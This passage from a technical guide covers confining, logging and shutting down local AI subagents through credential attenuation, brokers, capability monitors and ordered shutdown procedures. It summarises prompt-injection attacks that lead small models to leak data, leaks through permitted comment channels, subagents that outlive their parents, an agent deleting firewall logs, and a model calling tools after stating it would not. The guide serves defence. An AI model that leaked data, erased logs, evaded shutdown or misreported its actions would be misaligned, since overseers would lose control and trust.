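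| Fetching code from another organisation's repository | The proxy allows only the team's own | Copy it to the internal store |
| Opening a crash report that a log entry links to | The log reader has no network | Copy crash reports into the log directory before the job starts |

If approving a new destination takes days, developers will ask for broad exceptions or move their work to an unrestricted machine, so the team should name someone who can approve requests within an hour or two. Temporary entries should expire automatically, because few people remember to remove them when the task is finished.

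## Limiting credentials and delegated authority

The network rules let the coding agent reach the team's repository, but the agent's token determines what it can do there. If the token permits only reading, the repository's server rejects a request to delete a branch, whichever model led to it.

### Why the model makes no difference

Suppose the team keeps its code on GitHub. Each request carries a token, and GitHub checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested action on that repository. This check does not depend on whether the request came from a hosted Claude model, a small local model or a developer at a keyboard. If a job moves from a hosted model to downloaded weights, the model provider's screening, logging and bans no longer cover it, but GitHub's check still applies. GitHub also remains an outside party that can record the requests and cancel the token,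 although it never sees the prompts.

The check can't stop an unapproved model from using an ordinary token it finds in a file. It also protects only resources behind a service that requires a credential, so the logs on the server's own disk still depend on file permissions.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes that an agent should be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it, even if an attacker controls everything the model outputs. This standard suits open-weight models because a system that meets it doesn't rely on trained refusals.

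### Attenuation

Attenuation means passing on a credential in a form that allows less than the original and never more. If *A* is the set of actions that someone may take on particular resources, the rule for a subagent is:

*A*(subagent) ⊆ *A*(user) ∩ *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(task)

The symbol ∩ stands for what the sets have in common, and ⊆ means "is contained in". Suppose the developer responsible for the job can read and write all the company's repositories, the parent agent can read and write one of them, and the task requires reading one folder in it. Reading that folder is the only permission in all three sets. If the subagent starts another agent, its own authority becomes the parent's term in the formula, so a longer chain can't add authority.

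The software company Red Hat built a demonstration of this rule that omits the separate term for the task. In it, a user named Bob, who may see finance and administration documents, delegates to an agent that may see finance and engineering documents. When acting for Bob, the agent can open only finance and public documents. The system also refuses any agent request that isn't made on behalf of a user. The team's log job starts at night with no user present, so under that policy a named person would have to authorise it in advance.

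The task's term is the hardest to fill in because a parent agent describes tasks in ordinary language. *CAPMAS* (2026) calls it intractable to work out perfectly minimal permissions from arbitrary requests. A model can choose the permissions, but it may choose too many. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that cryptographic attenuation still prevents the subagent from getting more permissions than the parent had. For a job that repeats every night, a person can write the permissions once instead of having a model choose them.

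Macaroons, a token design from 2014, show how the cryptography works. They use a keyed hash *H*, a function whose output nobody can compute without the key, and whose key nobody can recover from the output. The issuer uses its secret key *K* to sign the original token as *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, identifier). To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "read only", the parent computes *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁). It then passes on the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀. The subagent can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove *c*₁ without knowing *s*₀. The service that receives the token recomputes the chain with the issuer's help and rejects a signature that doesn't match.

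CAPMAS uses macaroons because agents can narrow their permissions without contacting the issuer. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs the token it passes on, and every link back to the original must be valid when the token is used. Cancelling the parent's token therefore also disables the subagent's.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several kinds of restriction that a parent could add, including a time limit, a maximum number of uses and a single permitted recipient. A service can enforce only the kinds it supports, so something else has to enforce the rest.

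### What a subagent has when nobody issues it a credential

If the log reader runs under the coding agent's account, it can usually read the same files and environment variables (settings that a program passes to the programs it starts). Both often contain credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same problem with skills, packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Many skills run directly on the user's machine with all the access of the program that loads them, which is known as ambient authority. An audit of healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* (2026) found credentials in shell start-up files, project settings and configuration files that any account could read.

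A subagent can expose a token stored like this by accident. While looking for the setting that broke a test, it might print every environment variable. The repository token would then be in the model's context and the harness's log, and perhaps in the answer that goes to Anthropic. If the subagent used the token, GitHub would record the action under the parent's name.

### Issuing a credential to a local subagent

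The team can avoid this by giving the log reader a credential of its own.

1. Create a separate identity. The log reader should have its own operating-system account and its own name in the records, so that the team can tell its actions from the parent's.

2. Name the purpose. The credential should list the job, the permitted operation and the resource, for example "build 4127, read, payment tests". A request for anything else then fails even if the parent could have made it.

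3. Give it a short life. A credential that expires in minutes is useless to someone who finds it in an old log or backup. Expiry offers little protection during those minutes, because a program can copy a whole repository in seconds.

4. Bind it to one workload, meaning one running program or container. The program that checks the credential also checks which workload sent it, so a copy doesn't work elsewhere. SPIFFE, an open standard, and SPIRE, the software that implements it, give workloads identities for this purpose.

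5. Keep the underlying secret in a broker. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the real token, checks each request against the rules and contacts the service itself. The model can ask for an action but never receives the token.

The binding in step 4 doesn't stop an attacker who has a stolen token and can also present the workload's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi found that a stolen token worked in that case. On the team's server, any program running under the log reader's account might be able to present the log reader's identity, so no other program should use that account.

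Several designs use a broker. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) replaces direct access to secrets with a limited set of actions that a local broker carries out. *Caging the Agents* puts the broker in a container beside the agent's. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests to the broker but can't copy the keys.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a similar arrangement. A program without a credential sent a request to GitHub, which accepted it because the broker had added a credential outside the program's view. None of the program's 20 environment variables appeared to hold a secret, and none of the 12 credential files the researchers looked for existed. This shows that a broker can work without exposing the secret in the usual places, but it doesn't rule out exposure elsewhere.

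A broker does not make a permitted action safe. An agent allowed to push code through the broker can still push bad code, so the agent's permissions matter as much as where the token is stored.

### How much a narrow credential contains

Dantuluri and Sundi examined four systems that developers use to build agents for protections against misuse of legitimate authority, stolen tokens, attempts to gain more permissions, and subagents taken over by an attacker. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of these three confined an agent's authority by default. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Its authorisation rules tie each token to one server and make it expire quickly, but they don't narrow authority when a parent agent delegates to a subagent.

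They also compared nine existing standards with eight requirements, including narrowing authority at each step, quick cancellation and decisions made outside the model. No standard met all eight. Dantuluri and Sundi combined several of the standards in a broker of about 160 lines of code that exchanges the parent's token for a narrower one at each delegation. The broker blocked the four attacks, resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens.

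In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised subagent could carry out all 8,100 actions in the environment when it had its parent's token, but an average of 1.5 when it had a narrow one. The 1.5 mostly reflects how small the simulated tasks were. The more useful result is that this average doesn't grow when an organisation adds tools and data. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on these principles. They tested the broker without a live model and have not released its code. Their finding about the development frameworks is better supported, because an independent audit reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

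Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, let permissions change while an agent is working. Their compositional authorisation framework adds agents to an organisation's existing access rules without rewriting the rules for people. It records users, agents, delegations and resources as a graph, and checks the graph at each request. An agent may open a folder only if two conditions hold:

- an unbroken chain of delegations leads to the agent from a person who may open the folder;
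- the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the folder belongs.

A delegation can also carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement that several people approve it. Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent gains access unless both conditions hold. If someone removes a link in the only valid delegation chain, the next check fails, so nobody has to wait for a token to expire.

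One of their examples resembles the team's set-up. Alice lets a planning agent act for her, and the planner delegates document reading to one subagent and repository changes to another. The first subagent reads a document that contains an instruction to push code to production. The instruction may influence the subagent's reasoning, but the system blocks the push because the subagent has no delegation for the repository.

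The theorem covers the user's term in the attenuation rule better than the parent's. It requires the chain to start with a person who may open the folder, but it doesn't require every agent along the chain to have access. A subagent with its own session in the right area could therefore open a folder that its parent couldn't. Ibrahim and Li leave the exact ordering of wider and narrower permissions to whoever writes the policy, so a team that wants constraint inheritance has to add the condition that every agent in the chain has access.

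The checks add a modest delay to interactive work. With about 786,000 recorded relationships, a typical check took less than 7 milliseconds, but a minority of slow checks raised the average time to about 2.2 times that of the system without agents. The guarantee also depends on every access going through the checking system, so it doesn't cover a subagent that opens a file directly from the disk.

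### Permitted actions that do harm together

An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses this by recording the kinds of action taken during a session and refusing any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

Muruaga describes authority as four sets: resources *R*, action types *A*, classes of data *D* and forbidden combinations *X*. Delegation combines the parent's authority (1) with that of the subagent's role (2):

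(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The symbol ∪ means everything in either set. The subagent keeps only the permissions that both sides grant, but it must obey every prohibition from either side.

Muruaga proves two theorems about this design. One is that the resources a subagent can reach never increase along a chain of delegation, provided that each subagent starts with its parent's usage already counted against any shared limit.

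The other shows that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if the list of forbidden pairs is complete. Suppose a leak requires both reading a secret and sending a message, and the list forbids that pair. The system records whichever action comes first and refuses the second. It must handle requests one at a time, because two subagents acting at the same instant could otherwise both pass the check.

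The system's protection depends on a complete list. Without the system, all 544 data-theft attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through text that an agent reads, succeeded, and with it none did. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. The system was much weaker against attacks that need only one permitted action, such as a single harmful command, and 60.4% of those still succeeded.

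On another benchmark, AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's command directly, so the result didn't depend on whether a model would resist.

| Type of attack in AgentDojo | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking data | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The protection also interfered with legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and 13.9 points fewer when the system refused them outright. Muruaga also designed the attacks meant to adapt to the system, and outside attackers might find others.

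One of those attacks succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the record starts afresh each session. The team would need the log reader and its parent to share one record. Otherwise the log reader could read something confidential and the parent could send it out. The team would also need to forbid specific pairs of actions. The coding agent reads and pushes code all day, so a general ban on sending after reading would stop it from working, but the team could forbid it to push anything after it has opened customer data.

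### Leaks through an authorised destination

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) puts a monitor between agents and every action that moves data. Each agent holds a capability, a record of what it may do. The capability lists a purpose, the permitted data labels, operations and destinations, and the number of further delegations allowed. A subagent's capability can't allow anything that its parent's capability doesn't.

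The benchmark has five office workflows, including email, contracts and code review. The researchers placed hostile instructions in one of three places (tool results, shared memory or messages between agents) and tried three kinds of violation, for 45 cases in total. They ran two small open-weight models locally, and Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. The monitor blocked all of these actions. Both models are old, but they are small enough for the team's graphics card. Their results are a reason not to rely on a small subagent to ignore instructions in its logs.

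Any correct monitor would have blocked those actions, since each one went beyond what the agent's capability allowed. A longer test was more informative. In it, Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal. The monitor reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine, and all 45 harmless workflows still finished. All nine remaining leaks were in code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read.

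Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that such leaks are unavoidable for any monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of what an agent sends. If the monitor allows a comment, it must also allow one whose text is a secret but whose agent, purpose, data label, operation and destination are the same, because nothing it checks has changed. Anyone who can see the new comment can then read the secret.

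The proof doesn't depend on how DelegateGuard works, so writing better rules of the same kind won't remove the problem. Accurate data labels help when the agent isn't allowed to send data with the secret's label. In the code-review workflow, however, the agent had permission to handle the confidential vulnerability details and to post comments.

Checking the content closes this gap but can block legitimate work. In a smaller test of 26 attacks, a filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak but blocked four of five legitimate tasks. DelegateGuard let three attacks through and blocked no legitimate tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using capabilities everywhere and adding content checks for destinations that outsiders can see. If the team's repository is public, every comment and code change the coding agent makes would need a content check.

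The monitor also enforces any incorrect permissions it receives. When the researchers added one external web address to the permitted destinations for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor works only if agents can't open network connections that bypass it.

### Making a credential depend on the model

All four of these systems work without identifying the model an agent uses. The team might still want to release a credential only to a model it has tested, and it would then need some evidence of which model is running.

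Attestation gives another party signed evidence of which software is running on a machine. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Protected hardware hashes a program as it loads and signs the hash with a key tied to the hardware. A verifier checks the signature using the chip maker's certificates, then compares the hash with the expected one. Whoever controls the requested resource uses the result to decide whether to grant access.

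A match identifies the program but doesn't show that it behaves well. As *AI Identity* (2026) notes, protected hardware faithfully runs whatever code it receives.

The workload identity in step 4 doesn't identify the model either. According to the documentation for its *Agent plugin*, SPIRE can recognise a local program by its account, group, location and the hash of its program file, but the list doesn't include model weights. A model server is the same program whichever weights it loads, so its identity stays the same if someone swaps the approved weights for others.

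Signed evidence can cover the weights if the model server hashes them as it loads them. Imamura describes an open-source server that does this in protected hardware and includes the hash in the evidence. The verifier can rely on the hash because it has checked the server program. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a similar method and adds a fresh value from the verifier to each signature, so nobody can pass off old evidence as new. A broker could compare the hash with the team's approved list before releasing a credential. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) makes a related proposal, in which a token for an action works only with the attested software.

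The evidence would also have to cover the harness, because the harness and its tools use the credential. Otherwise the server could be running the approved model while the harness acted on output from a different model.

A hash taken at start-up also can't show whether the weights changed later. *AttestLLM* (2025) instead checks randomly chosen layers of a model while it runs on the user's device. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model, tools and instructions just before an agent runs, but only in a simulation that compares recorded values and produces no signed evidence.

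The team's server probably can't produce full evidence, because that requires a graphics card with confidential computing, which consumer cards generally lack. Physical access also weakens the evidence. Imamura cites an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys, which lets an attacker forge reports.

The team can use a simpler check. Its model server already stops if the weights don't match the approved list, and the launcher connects the log reader only to that server. The broker then issues credentials only for containers that the launcher has started. The agents can't change this arrangement without administrator rights, but outsiders can't verify it and have to trust the administrator.

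### A 15-minute credential for the log reader

The log reader's original job needs no repository credential. Suppose the team finds that the log reader gives better answers when it can also read the code of the failing tests, which is in one folder of the repository. The simplest solution is for the launcher to copy that folder into the container before the job starts. A credential is useful if the subagent has to choose between many files or versions as it works.

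GitHub can't issue exactly the credential the team wants. According to GitHub, a token for an installed app can cover selected repositories and permissions, never more than the app itself has, and expires after one hour. Git, the version-control software underneath, can't reliably protect part of a repository from someone who may fetch from it. Its documentation on *transfer data leaks* advises storing private data in a separate repository. A broker therefore has to enforce the 15 minutes and the single folder:

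1. An administrator creates a GitHub app that can only read this repository, and gives its key to the broker, which runs under its own account.
2. The launcher starts the log reader's container without the parent's files or environment variables. It asks the broker for a credential to read the test folder for 15 minutes from that container.
3. The broker obtains a one-hour token from GitHub and keeps it. It gives the container a different credential, which only the broker accepts.
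4. When the subagent asks for a file, the broker checks the time, the container and the file's full path. It then fetches the file and returns the text.
5. After 15 minutes the broker refuses further requests. If the job needs longer, the launcher has to ask for a new credential.

The container still has no network access. It reaches the broker through a second Unix socket like the one for the model server, and only the broker connects to GitHub.

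| Action | Can the log reader still do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read any file in the test folder | Yes, for 15 minutes | This includes a password that someone left there by mistake |
| Read another folder or repository | No | The broker refuses the path |
| Push code or delete a branch | No | Neither its credential nor the broker's token permits writing |
| Reveal the GitHub token | No | The broker never gives it the token |
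| Use the credential from another container | No | The broker accepts it from one container only |
| Share its access with another agent in the same container | Yes | The broker can't tell the two apart |
| Repeat what it has read after the credential expires | Yes | Expiry ends access but doesn't erase copies |
| Include the code in its answer | Yes | The parent receives the answer and sends it to Anthropic |
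| Persuade the parent to push a harmful change | Yes | The parent has its own write access |

The last two rows show why attenuation doesn't confine information. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) makes the same point in the other direction: limiting what a subagent can obtain from a permission system doesn't limit what its parent tells it.

The parent's token needs the same treatment, because the table is wrong if the log reader can still open a file containing a copy. The team can move that token to the broker and let the coding agent push only to branches that a person reviews before merging.

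A local model that the coding agent starts from its own shell will run under the agent's account, and the broker will treat the model's requests as the agent's. The model can push to the same branches as the agent and can't touch anything in the repository that the agent can't. This satisfies constraint inheritance for credentials too.

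## Recording, stopping and removing local subagents

The broker and GitHub attribute a local model's pushes to the coding agent, so the team needs its own records to find out which model made each push. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the American agencies CISA and NSA and partners in Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a similar problem in a procurement system. An attacker takes over a minor tool and acts through the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

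### What to record, and where

The team should first keep records on the shared model server. For each request, it should store the time, the full prompt and output, the hash of the loaded weights, and the account or container that sent it. Some servers log only that a request arrived, so the team may have to turn on fuller logging. Storage is no obstacle, since forty calls a night of 30,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, come to 4.8 MB, or less than 2 GB a year.

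The harness should record which parent started each subagent, and every tool call with its arguments, its result and whether a rule allowed it. By default, Claude Code writes each subagent's transcript to a file in the user's home directory and deletes it after 30 days. ZeroClaw doesn't log a separate entry when an agent starts a copy of itself. According to ZeroClaw, the operator has to notice a new session number partway through the parent's turn, though agents started by scheduled jobs are clearly labeled.

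The operating system can record which programs started, which files they opened and which connections they attempted. These records cover every route to a local model, and may be the only trace if a script loads its own weights instead of using the shared server. They would show that a program read a 4 GB file and ran for an hour, but not what anyone asked the model to do.

Comparing the three sets of records can reveal a subagent start that is missing from one of them. If the model server handled 40 requests and the harness recorded sending 35, some other program sent the remaining five. A short script could make this comparison every morning.

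How far the team can trust each record depends on the access the subagent had:

| Record | Subagent runs under the coding agent's account | Subagent gains administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Harness transcript in the home directory | It can change or delete the file | It can change or delete the file |
| Model server's log, kept under the server's own account | It can add misleading requests but can't change old entries | It can change or delete the log |
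| Operating-system log, kept by the administrator | It can't change the log | It can change the log or turn it off |
| Copy on another machine that only accepts additions | It can't change the copy | Earlier entries survive; later ones may be false or missing |

A subagent with permission to delete a log can destroy it without breaking into anything. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate, someone asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The team should therefore send each log entry to a second machine within seconds, using an account that the agents can't control.

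A hash chain helps detect later changes to the log. Each log entry *e*ᵢ gets a hash *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), which depends on all the entries before it, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. But an attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain, so the latest hash also has to be stored on the second machine.

A model's stated reasoning and final summary are not records of what it did. The harness acts on the tool request, and nothing forces the reasoning to match it. The Qwen model, for example, tried to upload data after writing that it would make no tool calls. Both can still help in deciding what to look for in the other logs. When a subagent finishes with programs still running, Nous Research's Hermes ends them and lists them in its own notice to the parent, which avoids relying on the subagent's account.

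These logs will contain customer data and possibly passwords, so only a few people should be able to read them. But someone has to check them for signs of misuse, because no provider is doing so.

Dantuluri and Sundi found that the development frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the MCP authorisation rules, all lacked a complete audit log that reveals tampering. The three frameworks also had no default way to cancel authority throughout a delegation chain, and MCP had only a partial one.

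### Why a subagent can outlive its parent

On Linux, a program can keep running after the program that started it ends, and the operating system gives it a new parent process. The team's log reader is further separated from the coding agent's harness because container software typically runs the container as its own service. Closing the harness may therefore leave the log reader running.

Some harnesses offer this persistence as a feature. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* explains that a separate supervisor process runs Claude Code's background sessions, which continue after the user closes the terminal. The exit command disconnects the user without stopping the session. Nous Research recommends a scheduled job for Hermes work that has to survive a restart.

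Restarting the software may also bring a subagent back. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that after a restart, interrupted subagents resume once OpenClaw has restored the authority of the person who started them. Explicitly stopping a subagent is permanent, so an operator should do this before restarting.

A copy of the model on another machine is out of reach of all these commands, and no provider can cut it off.

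### How current harnesses cancel subagents

"Corrigibility" (2015) proposes that any agents that an AI agent creates should also obey shutdown commands. A harness can partly enforce this in ordinary code by keeping a list of subagents and shutting them down together.

| Harness | What ends the subagents | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A shortcut that ends all background subagents in the session | Separate background sessions |
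| OpenClaw | An explicit stop of the parent's run, which reaches all its descendants | Commands deliberately started as independent; all subagents if the parent merely finishes or times out |
| Hermes Agent | A stop command, or closing the session | Scheduled jobs and background programs marked as persistent |
| ZeroClaw, copy of the parent | Ending the process that runs both agents | Scheduled jobs, if a separate process runs them |

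In OpenClaw, a general "abort" request reaches the subagents only if it names the parent's run. In Claude Code, a parent that stopped a subagent can revive it by sending it a message. If the user stopped the subagent, the parent can't revive it this way unless the user later resumes it.

The team's Claude Code agent would start a local model from the shell, so how Claude Code handles shell commands matters more than how it handles subagents. Anthropic states that exiting Claude Code ends its background commands. On macOS and Linux this includes programs that have detached themselves from the shell. If the user moves the session to the background instead of exiting, the commands keep running.

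A harness should also distinguish asking a subagent to stop from confirming that it has stopped. Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API* describes cancellation as a request that the subagent acts on at its next safe point. The status remains "cancel requested" until the subagent has ended. If the program that owns a Hermes subagent crashes, Hermes records the outcome as "unknown" because it can't determine what the subagent had already done. OpenClaw reports how many subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error.

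Time limits help when nobody is there to stop an agent. An example configuration for PraisonAI, another agent framework, sets a five-minute default limit and a ten-minute maximum, and cancels subagents along with their parent. A copied agent in ZeroClaw has no time limit of its own, and its parent waits until it finishes.

### Reports of orphaned processes

*The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a fault in OpenAI's Codex harness. Each new subagent started its own set of tool servers. When the subagent finished, Codex ended its shell processes but not the tool servers, which stayed in memory with no owner. The fix was a separate function to shut down the tool-server connections.

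Users have reported similar faults in other products. In October 2025, a Cursor user wrote in the forum thread *1.7.11* that Cursor displayed "Cancelled" but the agent's script ran until it ended by itself. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* describes several test programs that kept using the processor after the user closed the editor. A user of Google's Antigravity reported in *All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends* that leftover tool servers accumulated until the computer ran out of memory.

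In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, another Antigravity user had to end the leftover processes by hand and saw the same behaviour with three models from two companies, which suggests that the fault is in the harness rather than the models.

These reports show that a "Cancelled" label or a closed window doesn't prove that the work has stopped. They are individual reports, so they don't establish how often such faults occur. None involved a local model, but the operating system treats a local model server like any other program.

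### Shutting down in order

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring of agents, alerts, logs of actions and outcomes, and "mechanisms to interrupt or halt agent operations where necessary". The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) had announced on May 1, advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST began an initiative on AI agents early in the year and held a consultation on agent security and identity, with comments due by the spring.

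The team can turn this advice into a short procedure. Suppose the log reader starts at 02:00, and at 02:14:50 the launcher renews its 15-minute credential. At 02:15:00 someone orders a stop. The broker also serves other jobs and can't cancel one job's credential early.

1. Refuse new starts (02:15:05). An administrator disables the launcher, the scheduled jobs and any automatic restarts, and stops the broker from issuing new credentials. If this came later, the parent or a scheduler could replace each subagent as the team ended it.

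2. Revoke credentials (02:15:10). The team cancels the coding agent's token at GitHub and any other credential it can. This comes before the network step because the broker needs a connection to reach GitHub. It also works against copies on other machines, which no command on this server can end.

3. Cut the network (02:15:15). The team stops the proxy and closes the log reader's connections to the model server and the broker. A firewall change won't close those two, because they use Unix sockets. Deleting the socket files won't either, since connections that are already open keep working. The route to the logging machine stays open. Cutting the network before ending the programs prevents them from sending anything in their last seconds.

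4. End the whole process group (02:15:20). A Linux program can leave an ordinary process group, so the team should end the entire container and the control group that holds the coding agent's memory quota. Ending them one program at a time would give the remaining ones a chance to start more.

5. Free the device (02:15:30). The model server runs outside the log reader's container, so it is still running. The team cancels the current request and unloads the model, then uses the graphics driver's list to check that the card is empty.

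6. Check for leftovers (02:16, and again at 02:30). The team looks for programs under the agents' accounts, background sessions, scheduled jobs, open ports and unfamiliar large files. The second check comes after the last credential has expired. It includes the broker's and GitHub's logs, which would show any use of a credential after the stop order.

7. Preserve the records (by 02:40). The team copies the transcripts, the container's files and a record of the shutdown itself to the logging machine, and stores their hashes. This comes last so that the copy covers the earlier steps. The main logs should have been going there all night.

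If a subagent is deleting files, the team should end it before going through these steps. If the team suspects an attack, it can pause the control group between steps 3 and 4 and save the programs' memory, which will be lost when they end. Linux can pause all the programs in a control group with one command.

### How long access lasts after the order

If steps 3 and 4 work, the log reader loses its access within 20 seconds. If the container instead survives and its connection to the broker stays open, the credential issued at 02:14:50 works until 02:29:50, nearly 15 minutes after the order.

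If the broker keeps issuing credentials for a time *d* after the order and each credential lasts for a time *L*, a surviving subagent can have access for up to *d* + *L* after the order. A three-minute delay in step 1 would raise the limit from 15 minutes to 18, which is another reason to refuse new starts and renewals first.

The type of credential makes a large difference:

| What the surviving subagent can use | When its access ends |
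|---|---|
| A credential that the broker can cancel | 02:15:10 |
| The 15-minute credential, which it can't cancel | 02:29:50 |
| A one-hour GitHub token issued at 02:14:50, which nobody cancels | 03:14:50 |
| A permission that a service checks only at start-up | When that service restarts or rechecks it |
| A permanent token copied from a file | When someone cancels it |

The fourth row comes from a weakness the Australian Signals Directorate describes. In its example, a customer-support agent relies on stored permission decisions, so an attacker who has compromised one component can keep calling account functions that should require a permission check on every call.

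The best improvement for the team would be a list of cancelled credentials that the broker checks at every request. Dantuluri and Sundi built this into their broker, which also rejected a subagent's token once its parent's token was revoked. Their evidence covers whether the revocation mechanism exists and works, but not how long revocation takes in a running organisation. Credentials that expire sooner also reduce the delay before access ends.

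All these times are measured from the stop order, and the delay before the order may be much longer. If a blocked connection triggers an alert at 02:05 and nobody reads it until 08:00, that delay of almost six hours matters more than the 15-minute lifetime of a credential. The team could have such an alert trigger the first four steps automatically. A false alarm would then delay one diagnosis, which is acceptable for a log reader, but an automatic stop might not be acceptable for an agent that keeps a customer service running.

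The team should rehearse the shutdown with harmless subagents, including one that detaches from its shell and one that a scheduled job starts. It should measure the time from the shutdown order to the subagents' last action in the operating-system log.

### Removing the model

Stopping a subagent leaves its files in place. The team should first remove the model's hashes from the approved list so that the model server won't load it again. The team should then copy whatever the investigation needs and delete the subagent's definition, scheduled jobs and any saved sessions that someone could resume.

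If the model behaved suspiciously, the team should keep the weights where only an administrator can read them. Rerunning the same files with the same settings may be the only way to reproduce the behaviour, and the developer may have replaced the public version by the time the team investigates. If the model is merely out of date, the team can delete it, along with any copies in download caches and on test machines.

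The team can use the recorded hashes to search its other computers for exact copies. If a copy is on someone else's computer, the team can cancel the credentials it might use, but only the computer's owner can delete the copy.

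## What outsiders can enforce when the operator does not cooperate

The owner of another computer may want to keep the copy, and none of the team's controls apply on that computer. Suppose a second operator runs a hosted parent agent with a local subagent, as the team does, but without the launcher, proxy, broker and logs. The parent's provider can close this operator's account. If the operator then replaces the parent with another local model, no provider can cut off access. Any limit then has to come from someone else the operator depends on, or from the state.

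| Outsider | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service that receives requests, such as GitHub | The credential, the requests and their timing | A request, or the whole account | Work that never touches the service |
| A company that rents out computers | Who pays, which machine they use and how busy it is | To start or continue the rental | Machines the operator owns |
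| A site that distributes weights, such as Hugging Face | Which accounts or addresses download which files | Further downloads | Existing copies |
| The model's developer | Its own tests before release | To publish the weights | Private use after publication |
| A state | What companies report and investigators find | Exports, sales and services under its jurisdiction | Copies nobody reports, and most people abroad |

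### Services that receive requests

When the second operator's subagent changes a file on GitHub, GitHub receives a token, a network address and the change. The request may carry a label naming the program that sent it, but the operator can set that label to anything. GitHub can therefore enforce rules about accounts and actions, but not a rule against particular models. It could require attestation, but most consumer graphics cards can't supply it, so requiring it would shut out many honest users too.

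Rate limits apply per account or per address. If a service allows each account 5,000 requests an hour, one stolen token can't exceed that, but an operator with 20 accounts can send 100,000. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the service screens new accounts. For the most damaging actions, such as deleting a repository, a service can require a person to touch a physical security key. This stops any model that has only a token, but it also stops legitimate jobs that run at night with nobody present.

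A receiving service can also keep its own record of what an agent did to it. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face's log of the July intrusion by OpenAI's models held more than 17,000 events. The company used these to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. It did not need access to the attacking models to do this.

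### Companies that rent out computers

A cloud provider can check a customer's identity and payment details, but it usually can't tell which model the customer runs. A group of data-centre GPUs that is busy all night could be running GLM-5.3 or simulating proteins. The provider controls the software underneath an ordinary virtual machine, so it could technically read the machine's memory. Contracts and privacy law generally restrict this, and few businesses would rent from a provider that did it routinely. Confidential computing encrypts the memory so that the provider can't read it.

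Hosting providers tend to act on complaints, for example when a victim traces an attack to one of their IP addresses. They can then switch off the machine, which stops the model itself, not just its access to one service.

This control matters most for the largest models, which few people can run at home, whereas a 27-billion-parameter model needs only an ordinary gaming graphics card. Even for the largest models, the control is incomplete. Cornelißen, in *GLM-5.3*, lists compressed copies of that model starting at 217 GB, and calculates that a Mac with 512 GB of memory could barely load a 467 GB copy. That computer costs a little over €10,000. It would be slow for running many agents at once, but its owner would not need to rent hardware from a hosting provider.

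### Sites that distribute weights

A model hub can gate a model, which means people must log in and ask for permission before they download it. It can also disable the model's page. In September, Hugging Face listed *GLM-5.3* as neither gated nor disabled and counted 442,064 downloads. Automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, so this is not a count of people.

Taking down the page would leave many copies in place, even on the same site. The model's page, *GLM-5.3*, links to 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones. The Italian firm noze, in its article on *GLM-5.3*, found that one set of compressed copies had 74,544 downloads by 2 September. The hub could find exact copies by their hashes, but not the altered versions. It has no control over copies on other hubs or private disks.

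### The June 2026 withdrawal

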